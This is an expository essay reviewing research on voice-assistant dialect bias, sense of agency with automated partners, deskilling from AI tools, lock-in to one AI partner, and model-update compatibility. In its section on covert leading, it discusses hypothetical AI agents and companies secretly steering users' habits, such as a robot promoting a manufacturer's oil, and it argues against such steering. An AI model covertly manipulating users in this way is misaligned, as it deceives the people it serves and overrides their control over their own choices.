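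In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022), 30 Black older adults in Chicago and Detroit asked a Google Home speaker questions about health. Some reworded questions, over-pronounced words or avoided contractions such as "gonna" and "fixin". Others dropped the question and asked about something else. One said having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose", because speaking was supposed to be quicker.

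Some of these difficulties had little to do with dialect. The device responded to "Hey Google" but not to "Hi Google", and all but two participants had trouble with this. The wake phrase is arbitrary, and over half of the participants had never used such a device, so newcomers of any background might have struggled. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background was the more important cause of many breakdowns. Participants' accounts support the claim that it played a role, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish how large that role was.

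Repeated failures can also change how people feel about their own speech. An Atlanta participant in Liang and Wassink's survey said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Others blamed themselves even though they knew the technology was at fault.

Surveys can't easily show that the errors cause such feelings, because people who are already self-conscious may notice errors more. Wenzel, Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment for *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023). They randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few, which separates the effect of the errors from differences between the people who usually encounter them. Kaufman says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* that people can experience being misunderstood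 by a machine as a microaggression, or small slight, and that it can affect "self-esteem or your sense of belonging".

### How voices change

Recordings confirm that people talk differently to machines. Cohn, Segedin and Zellou (2022), in *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech*, had people read sentences to a recorded Siri voice and a recorded human voice. Both voices made the same staged errors, so differences in people's speech could not come from Siri making more mistakes. People spoke louder to Siri, with a lower average pitch and a narrower pitch range. Many of the differences developed during the conversation.

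After Siri got the final consonant of a word wrong, people also exaggerated their vowels more than they did after the human voice made the same error. Siri had got the vowel right, so some of this effort may have been misdirected.

Other experiments also found that people make an effort, but their results for pitch differed. In *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, by Cohn and Zellou, 53 people spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Amazon's Alexa than to a person. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) also found longer, higher-pitched speech to Alexa, especially from children, who raised their pitch further after a staged error. The devices, tasks and voices differed between these studies, and people may partly imitate the voice they are talking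 to, so people probably don't all adopt a single "machine voice".

People may adjust their speech before anything goes wrong. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024), speakers slowed down and varied their pitch less when they imagined talking to a voice assistant than when they imagined talking to a person. These differences did not depend on how often the speakers reported recognition errors. Imagined conversations are weak evidence about real ones, but the result suggests that people might not stop adjusting as soon as recognisers improve, because they would first have to discover that they could stop.

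It is also unclear how much the adjustments help. *Linguistic disparities in cross-language automatic speech recognition transfer from Arabic to Tashlhiyt* leaves open whether its recogniser would do better with speech addressed to a device. If such speech helps, a company that tests its recogniser on customers' everyday requests will credit the software with accuracy that comes partly from how the customers speak. If it doesn't, people are making an unnecessary effort.

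### Is this just ordinary accommodation?

People constantly adjust their speech to each other, which linguists call accommodation. They speak more slowly to someone who is hard of hearing and choose simpler words for a child. On one view, speaking carefully to a smart speaker is another example of this and no cause for special concern.

The recordings give this view some support. Cohn and Zellou found that people corrected errors in similar ways whether Alexa or a person had made them. Participants in Harrington and colleagues' study also compared their behaviour with the code-switching they already did around other people.

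When two people with different accents talk, both can adjust. A human listener can get used to an unfamiliar accent, ask about a strange word and remember the answer. Many speech recognisers stay the same until the developer updates them, and an update may make them worse. People also adjust their speech for social reasons. They may talk more like someone else to show friendliness or make a joke, and the other person may respond in kind. Someone who flattens their accent so that a device will set a timer gets no such social response.

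This contrast can make human conversation sound fairer than it is. A Black employee who drops a dialect at work may have colleagues who never change their own speech, and Harrington and colleagues describe such code-switching as a way of coping with prejudice. Having to change their speech for a machine in the kitchen, where they could otherwise talk as they liked, adds to that burden. The comparison with human accommodation explains why changing one's speech for a machine feels familiar, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmless.

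Graffiti, Palm's simplified alphabet, also required people to adapt to the machine, but all of Palm's customers had to learn it, and a chart showed them what to write. With a speech recogniser, some people can speak the way they grew up speaking, while others have to work out by trial and error which parts of their speech to change.

### Who does the work under each remedy?

Broader training data moves most of the work to the developer, but speakers still have to provide recordings. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, 76% said they would, and another 18% said they might. One participant, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" when recognition failed, was willing but expected to be paid.

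That seems fair, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose 1,000 speakers each spend an hour recording, and the improved recogniser saves 100,000 people a minute a day. The recordings take 1,000 hours and save about 1,667 hours on the first day. But each contributor who uses the recogniser needs 60 days to get their own hour back. The survey also found that 63% of people would pay for better recognition of their dialect. If a company charged them for it, they would be paying extra for what mainstream speakers already get in the ordinary product.

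Testing each accent separately before a release requires less of speakers, since developers can reuse existing recordings. It wouldn't improve a recogniser by itself, but it would show when an update had made the recogniser work worse for one group. Developers would also have to ask people what counts as a correct transcript. Mengesha and colleagues recommend finding out how African American users want their speech written down, because someone who says "fixin to" may or may not want the software to change it.

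Accent conversion changes the sound of speech before it reaches the recogniser, without changing the recogniser itself. If it succeeds, the speaker does no extra work. But the conversion software also has to handle the original accent, so it may need the same recordings that the recogniser lacked, and any mistake it makes passes into the transcript. *ACES* (2026) reports that weakening the information about accent inside one recogniser could widen the gap between groups. That method doesn't convert the sound, so the result doesn't rule out accent conversion, but it suggests that removing signs of an accent can also remove information the recogniser needs to identify the words.

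Mengesha and colleagues also suggest personal models, which learn the speech patterns of one user. In this design the software follows the person, and it could help people whose speech is unusual even within their own community. Users still have to provide examples or correct mistakes, though, and those the original recogniser understood least would have the most to correct. The model could also learn the wrong voice if someone always puts on a "white voice" for Siri, so the software should ask for samples of how they talk to friends.

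## Do people keep their sense of agency and autonomy when the machine leads?

People usually know when they drop their accent for a voice assistant, but they may not notice an agent changing their other habits, such as where they reach for the frying pan. Whether that matters depends on which of three things they lose. Actual control is how far a person's actions determine what happens. The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an outcome by one's own action. Autonomy is the capacity to choose and act on one's own goals and reasons.

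A sense of agency, actual control and autonomy can each occur without the others. A child who turns a toy steering wheel in the back of a car may feel like the driver, but doesn't control the car and didn't choose where to go. A passenger who decides to visit a friend by train is acting on their own reasons, but neither drives the train nor feels that they do. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) mentions Ouija boards, where people move the pointer themselves without deciding to and with little feeling of doing it.

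### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest measure is to ask people how much control they felt. But they may answer by working out what must have happened, or credit themselves because things went well.

Researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency through intentional binding, in which people judge the interval between a voluntary action and its result to be shorter than it was. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes early evidence linking binding to voluntary action. When researchers triggered a movement with magnetic brain stimulation, the interval seemed longer instead.

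Coyle and colleagues measured binding in 18 people using an on-screen clock whose hand went round every 2.56 seconds. People pressed a button and heard a beep 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the clock hand was when they pressed in some trials, and where it was at the beep in others. Compared with trials that had only a press or only a beep, the press seemed 7 milliseconds later and the beep 36 milliseconds earlier, so the interval felt like about 207 milliseconds. It felt like about 141 milliseconds when people tapped their own arm instead of a button.

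A quicker method is to ask people to estimate the interval directly. This also works when they need to watch something other than a clock.

Coyle and colleagues conclude that people have a greater sense of agency when they tap their arm. Their conclusion follows only if binding measures the sense of agency and nothing else, which other researchers dispute.

### Agency or causation?

People may judge two events to be closer in time just because they think one caused the other. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) calls this causal binding and says intentions may play no special role in it. If so, binding should also occur when someone watches an event they had no part in causing.

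*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a 2019 study led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, tested this in virtual reality. People pressed a button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong whether people pressed the button or watched the recording, but they reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

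Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. They ran three experiments, each with 26 people. The true intervals were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, an average of 467 milliseconds.

| Average estimate of the interval | Person pressed the button | Recorded hand pressed it | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
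| Experiment 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Experiment 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

In all three experiments, the interval seemed shortest when people pressed the button themselves. The last experiment followed the original most closely, because each person watched their own recorded movements. Wiesing and Zimmermann suggest that less precise hand tracking may have affected the earlier study, but they don't know why the results differ.

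Causation probably still plays some part in temporal binding. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports that children and adults judged an interval to be shorter when an experimenter caused the effect than when the two events were unrelated, and shorter still when they caused the effect themselves. This extra binding may not come from intention, since someone who presses a button also feels their arm move. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite evidence that clock results and direct estimates don't correlate, so the two methods may measure different things. Binding is most informative when researchers compare similar actions that have similar effects and also ask for ratings.

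### How much can a machine take over?

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) compared four levels of automation in a flight simulator. The 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in flying. They had to change course when another aircraft appeared in their path.

At the lowest level of automation, the person chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the autopilot chose the heading, and the person set it and pressed the button. At the third, the autopilot also set the heading, and the person only pressed the button. At the highest level, the autopilot did everything while the person watched. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later reported whether the manoeuvre had worked.

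With each increase in automation, people judged the interval before the message to be longer and their own part in causing the manoeuvre to be smaller. The level of automation had no clear effect on their estimates of the shortest interval. Within individuals, interval estimates and judgements of their own part were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84. But each correlation was based on only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

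At the three lower levels, people pressed the same button and then waited for the same message, so the differences between those levels must come from what happened before the press. This suggests that choosing a course adds to the sense of agency. The lower ratings were accurate, because people were doing less. A weaker sense of agency isn't necessarily a mistake or a harm.

A second experiment by Coyle and colleagues suggests that some help leaves the sense of agency intact. Twenty-four people used a mouse to move a pointer to either of two targets, and heard a beep shortly after the pointer arrived. A program pulled the pointer towards the nearer target. At the highest setting, the pointer kept going even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

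| Help from the program | Strength setting | Average error in judging the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | 6 | +9.9 ms |
| High | 9 | +4.5 ms |

A negative error means people judged the interval to be shorter than it was, which the researchers take as a sign of more agency. Mild help made no detectable difference, although people's comments suggest they noticed it. Medium help raised the estimates by about 26 milliseconds, and high help had no clear further effect.

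Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a tipping point. The evidence is fairly weak, because the overall difference between the four levels was only borderline significant and they tested no settings between mild and medium. They also designed the task so that the program would almost never misread which target a person wanted. A kitchen robot that sometimes fetches the wrong pan might weaken the cook's sense of agency even if it helps very little.

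The program in this experiment helped people reach a target they had chosen, whereas the autopilot chose the heading itself. That may be why mild help did so little to reduce people's sense of agency. But medium help also left the choice to the person and still seemed to reduce their sense of agency, so keeping the choice may not be enough to preserve it.

### Taking instructions from a robot

*When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019) tested the effect of choice more directly in two experiments, with 60 and 48 people. Participants pressed a left or right key. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes a person or a small humanoid robot told them which to press. The key produced a tone in the first experiment and a neutral, positive or negative image in the second.

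Binding and ratings of control were both higher when people chose for themselves. It made no clear difference whether the instructions came from a person or the robot. *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions*, Barlas's (2022) slides on the study, reports that it also made no difference whether people were told the robot made its own decisions or followed a fixed program. The effects of choice were moderate, accounting for about 6% to 11% of the variation once other factors were set aside.

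People may care much more about choosing what to cook than about a trivial choice between two keys. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which the sense of agency was stronger when people had more options. A robot that proposes three dishes might therefore leave the cook feeling more in charge than one that chooses the dish itself.

Success can strengthen the sense of agency. In Barlas's second experiment, people gave higher control ratings after positive images, and *The sense of agency during skill learning in individuals and dyads* found that the sense of agency grew as people got better at a task. An agent that leads well may therefore restore some of the sense of agency it takes away. A cook who makes an excellent soufflé by following a robot's instructions may feel more in control than one who improvises and fails.

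### Sharing an action with a robot

The two measures can also disagree. *Sense of agency in joint action* (2024) reviews an experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) in which pairs of people moved linked handles and could feel each other's force through them. Sometimes the researchers secretly replaced one partner with a robot. Binding occurred only with a human partner, but people rated their own contribution higher with the robot. A designer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the robot left people more in charge, although binding suggests the opposite.

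The review found that when a computer or robot replaced a human partner, people consistently lost binding for both their own actions and their partner's. The kind of machine also seems to matter. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues (2022) had 28 people share a task with another person, a simple motor or a humanoid robot. Participants' sense of agency, measured from their estimates of time, fell sharply with the motor but was stronger with the robot than with the motor.

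Designers should not necessarily make robots seem as human as possible, though. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) report that people feel less agency themselves when they see a robot as acting intentionally. If a robot's appearance alone can change the sense of agency, it may also make people feel more in control without giving them any more control.

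A robot's timing may matter as well. *The role of sensory motor information on agency attribution in human-robot interaction* concludes that people feel more shared agency when a humanoid robot anticipates and adapts to their timing. But in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026), an exploratory analysis of brain recordings suggested that people may disengage from a joint action earlier when their partner is a robot.

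These findings don't transfer easily to text-based AI assistants. Measuring binding requires an action and an effect that a person can time, and the differences are usually tens of milliseconds. Someone who spends an afternoon revising a report with a chatbot makes hundreds of small decisions, many of which have no immediate effect. Researchers could instead ask people which ideas were theirs and compare the answers with a record of the conversation.

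### Why people hand over the lead

If leading strengthens people's sense of agency, we might expect them to hold on to the lead. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected participants to prefer partial control over their team's work. They recruited 24 people around a university campus for a simulated factory job. Each person worked with a robot and a human assistant to collect eight kits of parts and assemble a Lego model.

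Every participant worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all the tasks. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

People preferred to let the robot assign all the tasks. Planning then took an average of 30 seconds, compared with 108 seconds when people chose only their own tasks and about five minutes when they assigned all the tasks themselves. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) had similarly concluded, in an earlier paper of the same title, that people would rather be part of an efficient team than keep a role in scheduling that makes the team less efficient.

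The participants were not factory workers, and each trial lasted about 15 minutes. Someone who has planned a team's work for ten years may value that role in a way a volunteer does not. The researchers had also told participants to minimize planning and assembly time, so handing the planning to a faster scheduler was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

The result seems to conflict with the Overcooked study by McDonald and Gonzalez, in which people preferred a partner whose settings they had chosen. But choosing a few settings is quicker and less tedious than assigning 16 pieces of work among three workers. Experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues also showed that people differ in how willing they are to follow a robot. An agent should therefore ask people which parts of a job they want to lead. For example, a cook may be happy to let a robot plan the shopping but want to season the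 soup themselves.

People can exercise autonomy by choosing to hand over a decision. Those who preferred the robot's schedule knew the robot was making it, had tried the alternatives, and could say why they gave up some control.

### Feeling in control is not enough

Designers have good reasons to protect the sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* discusses accidents, such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which suggest that operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails. Researchers have proposed a weak sense of agency as one cause, along with the skill people can lose when they leave the work to a machine.

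But a designer can make people feel more in control without giving them more control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people feel more control over an automated object when it responds to their actions in ways unrelated to the task. This might keep an operator attentive, but it could also make people feel responsible for the machine's decisions.

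People may keep their full sense of agency when a machine leads them covertly. Participants in experiments by Chasnov and colleagues still moved the mouse themselves and looked for the shortest bar while a machine steered them towards its own optimum. A company could change its customers' habits without telling them and still truthfully report that they felt in control.

### The case against covert leading

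The objection to this kind of influence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are entitled to shape their own ways of working.
2. An agent that changes those ways without their knowledge bypasses that entitlement.
3. Covert leading therefore wrongs people, even when it helps them.

The first premise is most convincing in a cook's own kitchen. In a restaurant, the owner may decide where the pans go, but a cook who hears about a new layout can still object, ask for time to learn it or look for another job. The cook can't do any of these things if a robot changes their habits without their noticing. So the premise should be that people are entitled to know about changes to how they work and to respond to them, even if someone else makes the final decision.

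The second premise is too broad. People constantly pick up habits from friends and flatmates without noticing, and nobody wrongs them. A robot with one fixed routine can also change a cook's habits even if nobody planned it. The premise is more plausible if it applies only when an agent, or the company behind it, aims to change someone's habits and relies on them not noticing. For example, a robot might move the frying pan a few centimetres closer to the stove each week so that the cook never has a reason to object.

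If the cook ends up with a better kitchen by the cook's own standards, a defender of covert leading can say that nobody has lost anything. One reply is that the robot might have been wrong. The cook may keep the pan away from the stove because a visiting grandchild grabs at handles. The risk of error is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the robot wrongs the cook when its guess is right.

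Objecting to an agent that leads people covertly, even when the results are good, requires the idea that making one's own decisions matters apart from the results. If a friend secretly rearranges someone's bookshelves and the owner likes the new order, the friend has still made a decision that belonged to the owner. People who think only results matter will reject this idea, but they can still oppose covert leading in practice, because people who discover it may stop trusting the agent even when its advice is good.

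The owner seems to have some complaint, but it may be small, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Few people would mind a robot quietly moving a knife away from the edge of a counter.

### Consent, disclosure and reversibility

Consent can remove the complaint. If the cook says "arrange the kitchen however works best, and don't ask me each time", the robot can move the pan without bypassing anyone's decision. But the permission covers only what the cook could reasonably have had in mind. It doesn't allow the robot to get the cook to use more of a particular brand of oil, and it doesn't count as consent from anyone else who cooks there.

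When an agent discloses that it is trying to change a person's habit, the person can object even if they never gave permission. The agent may still be able to change the habit after disclosing this. In the table-carrying experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people were no less willing to change when the robot spoke openly than when it pushed in silence.

The robot should also give its reason. If it explains that the pan is easier to reach by the stove, the cook can answer that the grandchild can reach it there too. A sentence in the manual saying that the robot "may adapt household routines" gives the cook almost nothing to respond to. The robot doesn't need to announce every small change. Once a week, it could list the habits it is trying to change and let the cook cross some off.

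Reversibility limits the damage when an agent is wrong. Putting the pan back takes a few seconds, although the cook may keep reaching for the stove for a while. But someone who doesn't know that a habit has changed has no reason to change it back. Reversibility makes it safer for an agent to lead openly, but does much less to excuse leading covertly.

### Teachers also steer

Good teachers influence their pupils without announcing every step. A piano teacher may choose a piece because it exercises a weak finger and say only that the pupil will enjoy it. If this is acceptable, it can seem unfair to hold a robot to a stricter standard.

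The pupil has asked for lessons, though, and wants to play better. The pupil can also ask why the teacher chose the piece, and the exercise works just as well after the teacher explains. A robot's influence is closer to teaching if it would also work after the robot explained it. If a cook would stop using an oil after learning that the robot had been promoting it for its manufacturer, the influence depended on hiding this from the cook.

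Sometimes the explanation has to come afterwards. A driving instructor who calls for an emergency stop can't warn the learner without spoiling the exercise, but can explain it a minute later. The robot that Nikolaidis and colleagues designed to fail on purpose is a harder case. When it knocked a bin off the table, people learned something true about what it couldn't do, and they could use that knowledge even if they later found out the failure was deliberate. That makes the failure more like a lesson than a trick, but a robot that can talk has less excuse for staging one, because it could tell people about its limits instead.

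People can also object when human teachers steer them covertly. A piano teacher who secretly guides pupils towards a friend's expensive summer school wrongs them, even if some enjoy it. But a teacher has a limited number of pupils, who can compare notes, while a company can change how a million robots behave with one update. Suppose each robot's owner chooses a cooking oil once a day, and the robots switch one choice in a hundred to the manufacturer's brand. Each cook is affected about four times a year and will probably never notice, while the company gains 10,000 choices a day. Only someone with records from many kitchens could detect the pattern, so the cooks would need an independent auditor with access to those records.

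## What becomes of skills formed around one AI partner?

People who work with an agent for months get better at some things and stop practising others. A cook whose robot judges when the bread is done may lose that skill, and the cook's daughter, who learns to bake with the same robot, may never acquire it. The cook may also become expert at running this robot but find that expertise useless with any other.

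Each loss needs a different remedy. A cook who is losing the skill needs practice, while the daughter needs a robot that teaches. Neither would help someone whose skill is intact but whose robot is no longer sold.

### When an old skill fades

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

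In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced detection software, where 19 experienced endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. That is about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

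The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not assign doctors to the software at random, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection. One of them, Marcin Romańczyk, found the result surprising and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame, Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune.

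A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

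| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. The trial could still have missed a modest change, since the data are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points in either group. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

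The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, citing an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. That habit might wear off once doctors know that nothing will mark the polyps for them. A quick recovery would help a hospital that stops using the software, but not a patient examined on the day it breaks down.

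Pedersen and colleagues discuss another study, in which Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after a hospital introduced the software. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But the study lasted three years, and any improvement from ordinary experience in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

How much a fading skill matters depends on how often people work without the agent. Suppose software raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 32% when it is on, but the rate without it falls to 22.4%. If the hospital uses the software for half its patients, it finds adenomas in 27.2% of them overall, which is below the original 28.4%. If it uses the software for 80% of patients, the overall rate is about 30%. The overall rate improves only if more than five in eight patients get the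 software.

### When a new skill never forms

Someone who uses AI from the beginning may not develop the skill that an experienced endoscopist could lose, and good results at work can hide its absence.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

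The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper says 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, though all 26 finished both tasks and four people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves.

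Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
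| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they ask it to explain things. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra effort alone did not seem to help.

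The quiz came straight after the coding tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job. A programmer who had to use it again the next week might have caught up. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents that need even less human participation. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied coding agents of this kind, which, according to its subtitle, improve productivity but harm understanding.

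A larger experiment in school mathematics tested whether a different design would help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; also published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing answers and included advice from teachers, and some with only their books and notes. According to PsyPost, the students practised in four 90-minute sessions.

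| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | about the same |

These figures, which KQED reports, suggest that practice results are a poor guide to learning. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a success. Students with the tutor version did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but no better on the test. The safeguards prevented most of the harm but produced no measurable benefit.

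Teaching by AI can produce lasting gains, as it did for the drivers who practised reversing, and some evidence from medicine suggests the same. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with detection software got better results when they later examined patients. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

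### When a skill works with only one partner

Someone can learn a lot from working with an agent but gain mostly partner-specific skills, which are valuable with that agent and of little use with any other. For example, a cook may know that one robot takes "soon" to mean five minutes, burns anything described as "crispy" and needs to hear the quantity before the ingredient.

Economists have long studied the same problem in employment. In *Human Capital* (1964), Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. A nurse who learns to read X-rays can use that skill at any hospital, but knowing where one hospital keeps its forms is useful only there. Becker argued that workers tend to pay for general training, for instance by accepting lower wages while they learn, because a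 firm that paid for it could lose the trained worker to a competitor. With specific training, the firm and the worker have reason to share the cost, since each loses something if they part.

A person and an AI company are less evenly matched. A customer who leaves may lose months of learning, while a company with millions of customers is hardly affected. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem. Once someone has invested in a skill that works with only one partner, that partner can demand better terms for itself, because leaving would mean starting again.

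Suppose a cook plans to use a kitchen robot for one more year. Two companies rent out equally good robots at the same price. Learning to use either one well takes 12 hours, and the cook values an hour at $10, so the learning time is worth $120. The skill then saves the cook $15 worth of time a month, or $180 over the year, for a net gain of $60.

After the cook has learned to use the first robot, its maker raises the rent. Learning to use the other robot would cost another $120, or $10 a month over the year, so the maker can charge almost $10 a month more before the cook has a reason to switch. At that price the cook keeps only about $5 of the $15 monthly benefit, or $60 over the year, which is half of what the cook spent on learning to use the first robot.

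A cook who expects this may decide not to learn, and then no one gets the $60 gain. If half the skill worked with the other robot, changing would cost only $60, the maker could add at most $5 a month, and the cook would break even. The maker can charge less extra when more of the skill carries over to the other robot.

Competition limits the problem. The other company could offer $120 off to anyone who switches robots, or the first could offer new customers a discount to make up for later price rises. A contract that fixes the rent for a year would also protect the cook. But people often start using a free chatbot without thinking about how hard it will be to leave, and the company can change terms other than the price, for example by showing more advertisements.

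A company can also withdraw the partner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then, after complaints, restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 100,000 people in a service with 100 million daily users. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 much more notice, announcing in June 2025 that it would retire the model in January 2026.

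These cases show that a familiar partner can disappear quickly, but they don't measure how much skill people lost. Many who objected to losing GPT-4o missed its warm manner, but they may have worked just as well with the next model. Some prompting skills should also carry over to a newer model.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

An update can make an agent more accurate but undermine what its user has learned about when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among the elderly. If she still trusts it on those patients, she may make mistakes she would not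 have made before.

The researchers tested this with a game played by paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI called Marvin classified an object as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's answer, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing that round. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a blue square.

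Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI partner, to 85%. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they did worse than teams with no update because people had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

The payoffs show how this can happen. A worker who knows all of the original Marvin's weak spots earns $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting 80 right answers. Suppose the updated Marvin gets all the blue squares right but gets 15 other objects in every 100 wrong. A worker who still distrusts only blue squares now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. After learning the new weak spots, the worker would earn $3.40.

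In this example, a worker who takes ten rounds to notice the change loses about 30 cents and needs another 150 rounds with the better Marvin to earn that back. Performance also settled again in the game after the disruption. So an incompatible update may be worthwhile for people who will use the agent for years, but frequent updates could disrupt their work before they have made up the losses from the last one.

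Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the Marvin example, it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They also trained programs to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every program more accurate, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

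To reduce new errors, the researchers add a penalty to the training. Ordinary training minimizes a loss L, which measures how badly the program does on its examples. Their version minimizes L + λD, where D is the loss only on the examples the old version got right. If λ is 1, the new version's mistakes on those examples count double. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

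A company usually sends everyone the same update, but people rely on different parts of an agent. A doctor who treats only children doesn't need the program to remain reliable for elderly patients. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to particular users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. But the company then has to maintain different versions for different people.

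Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that new versions made some mistakes that old versions had not, especially when the new version was only slightly better overall. An additional trained component, a compatibility adapter, reduced these errors while mostly keeping the improvement.

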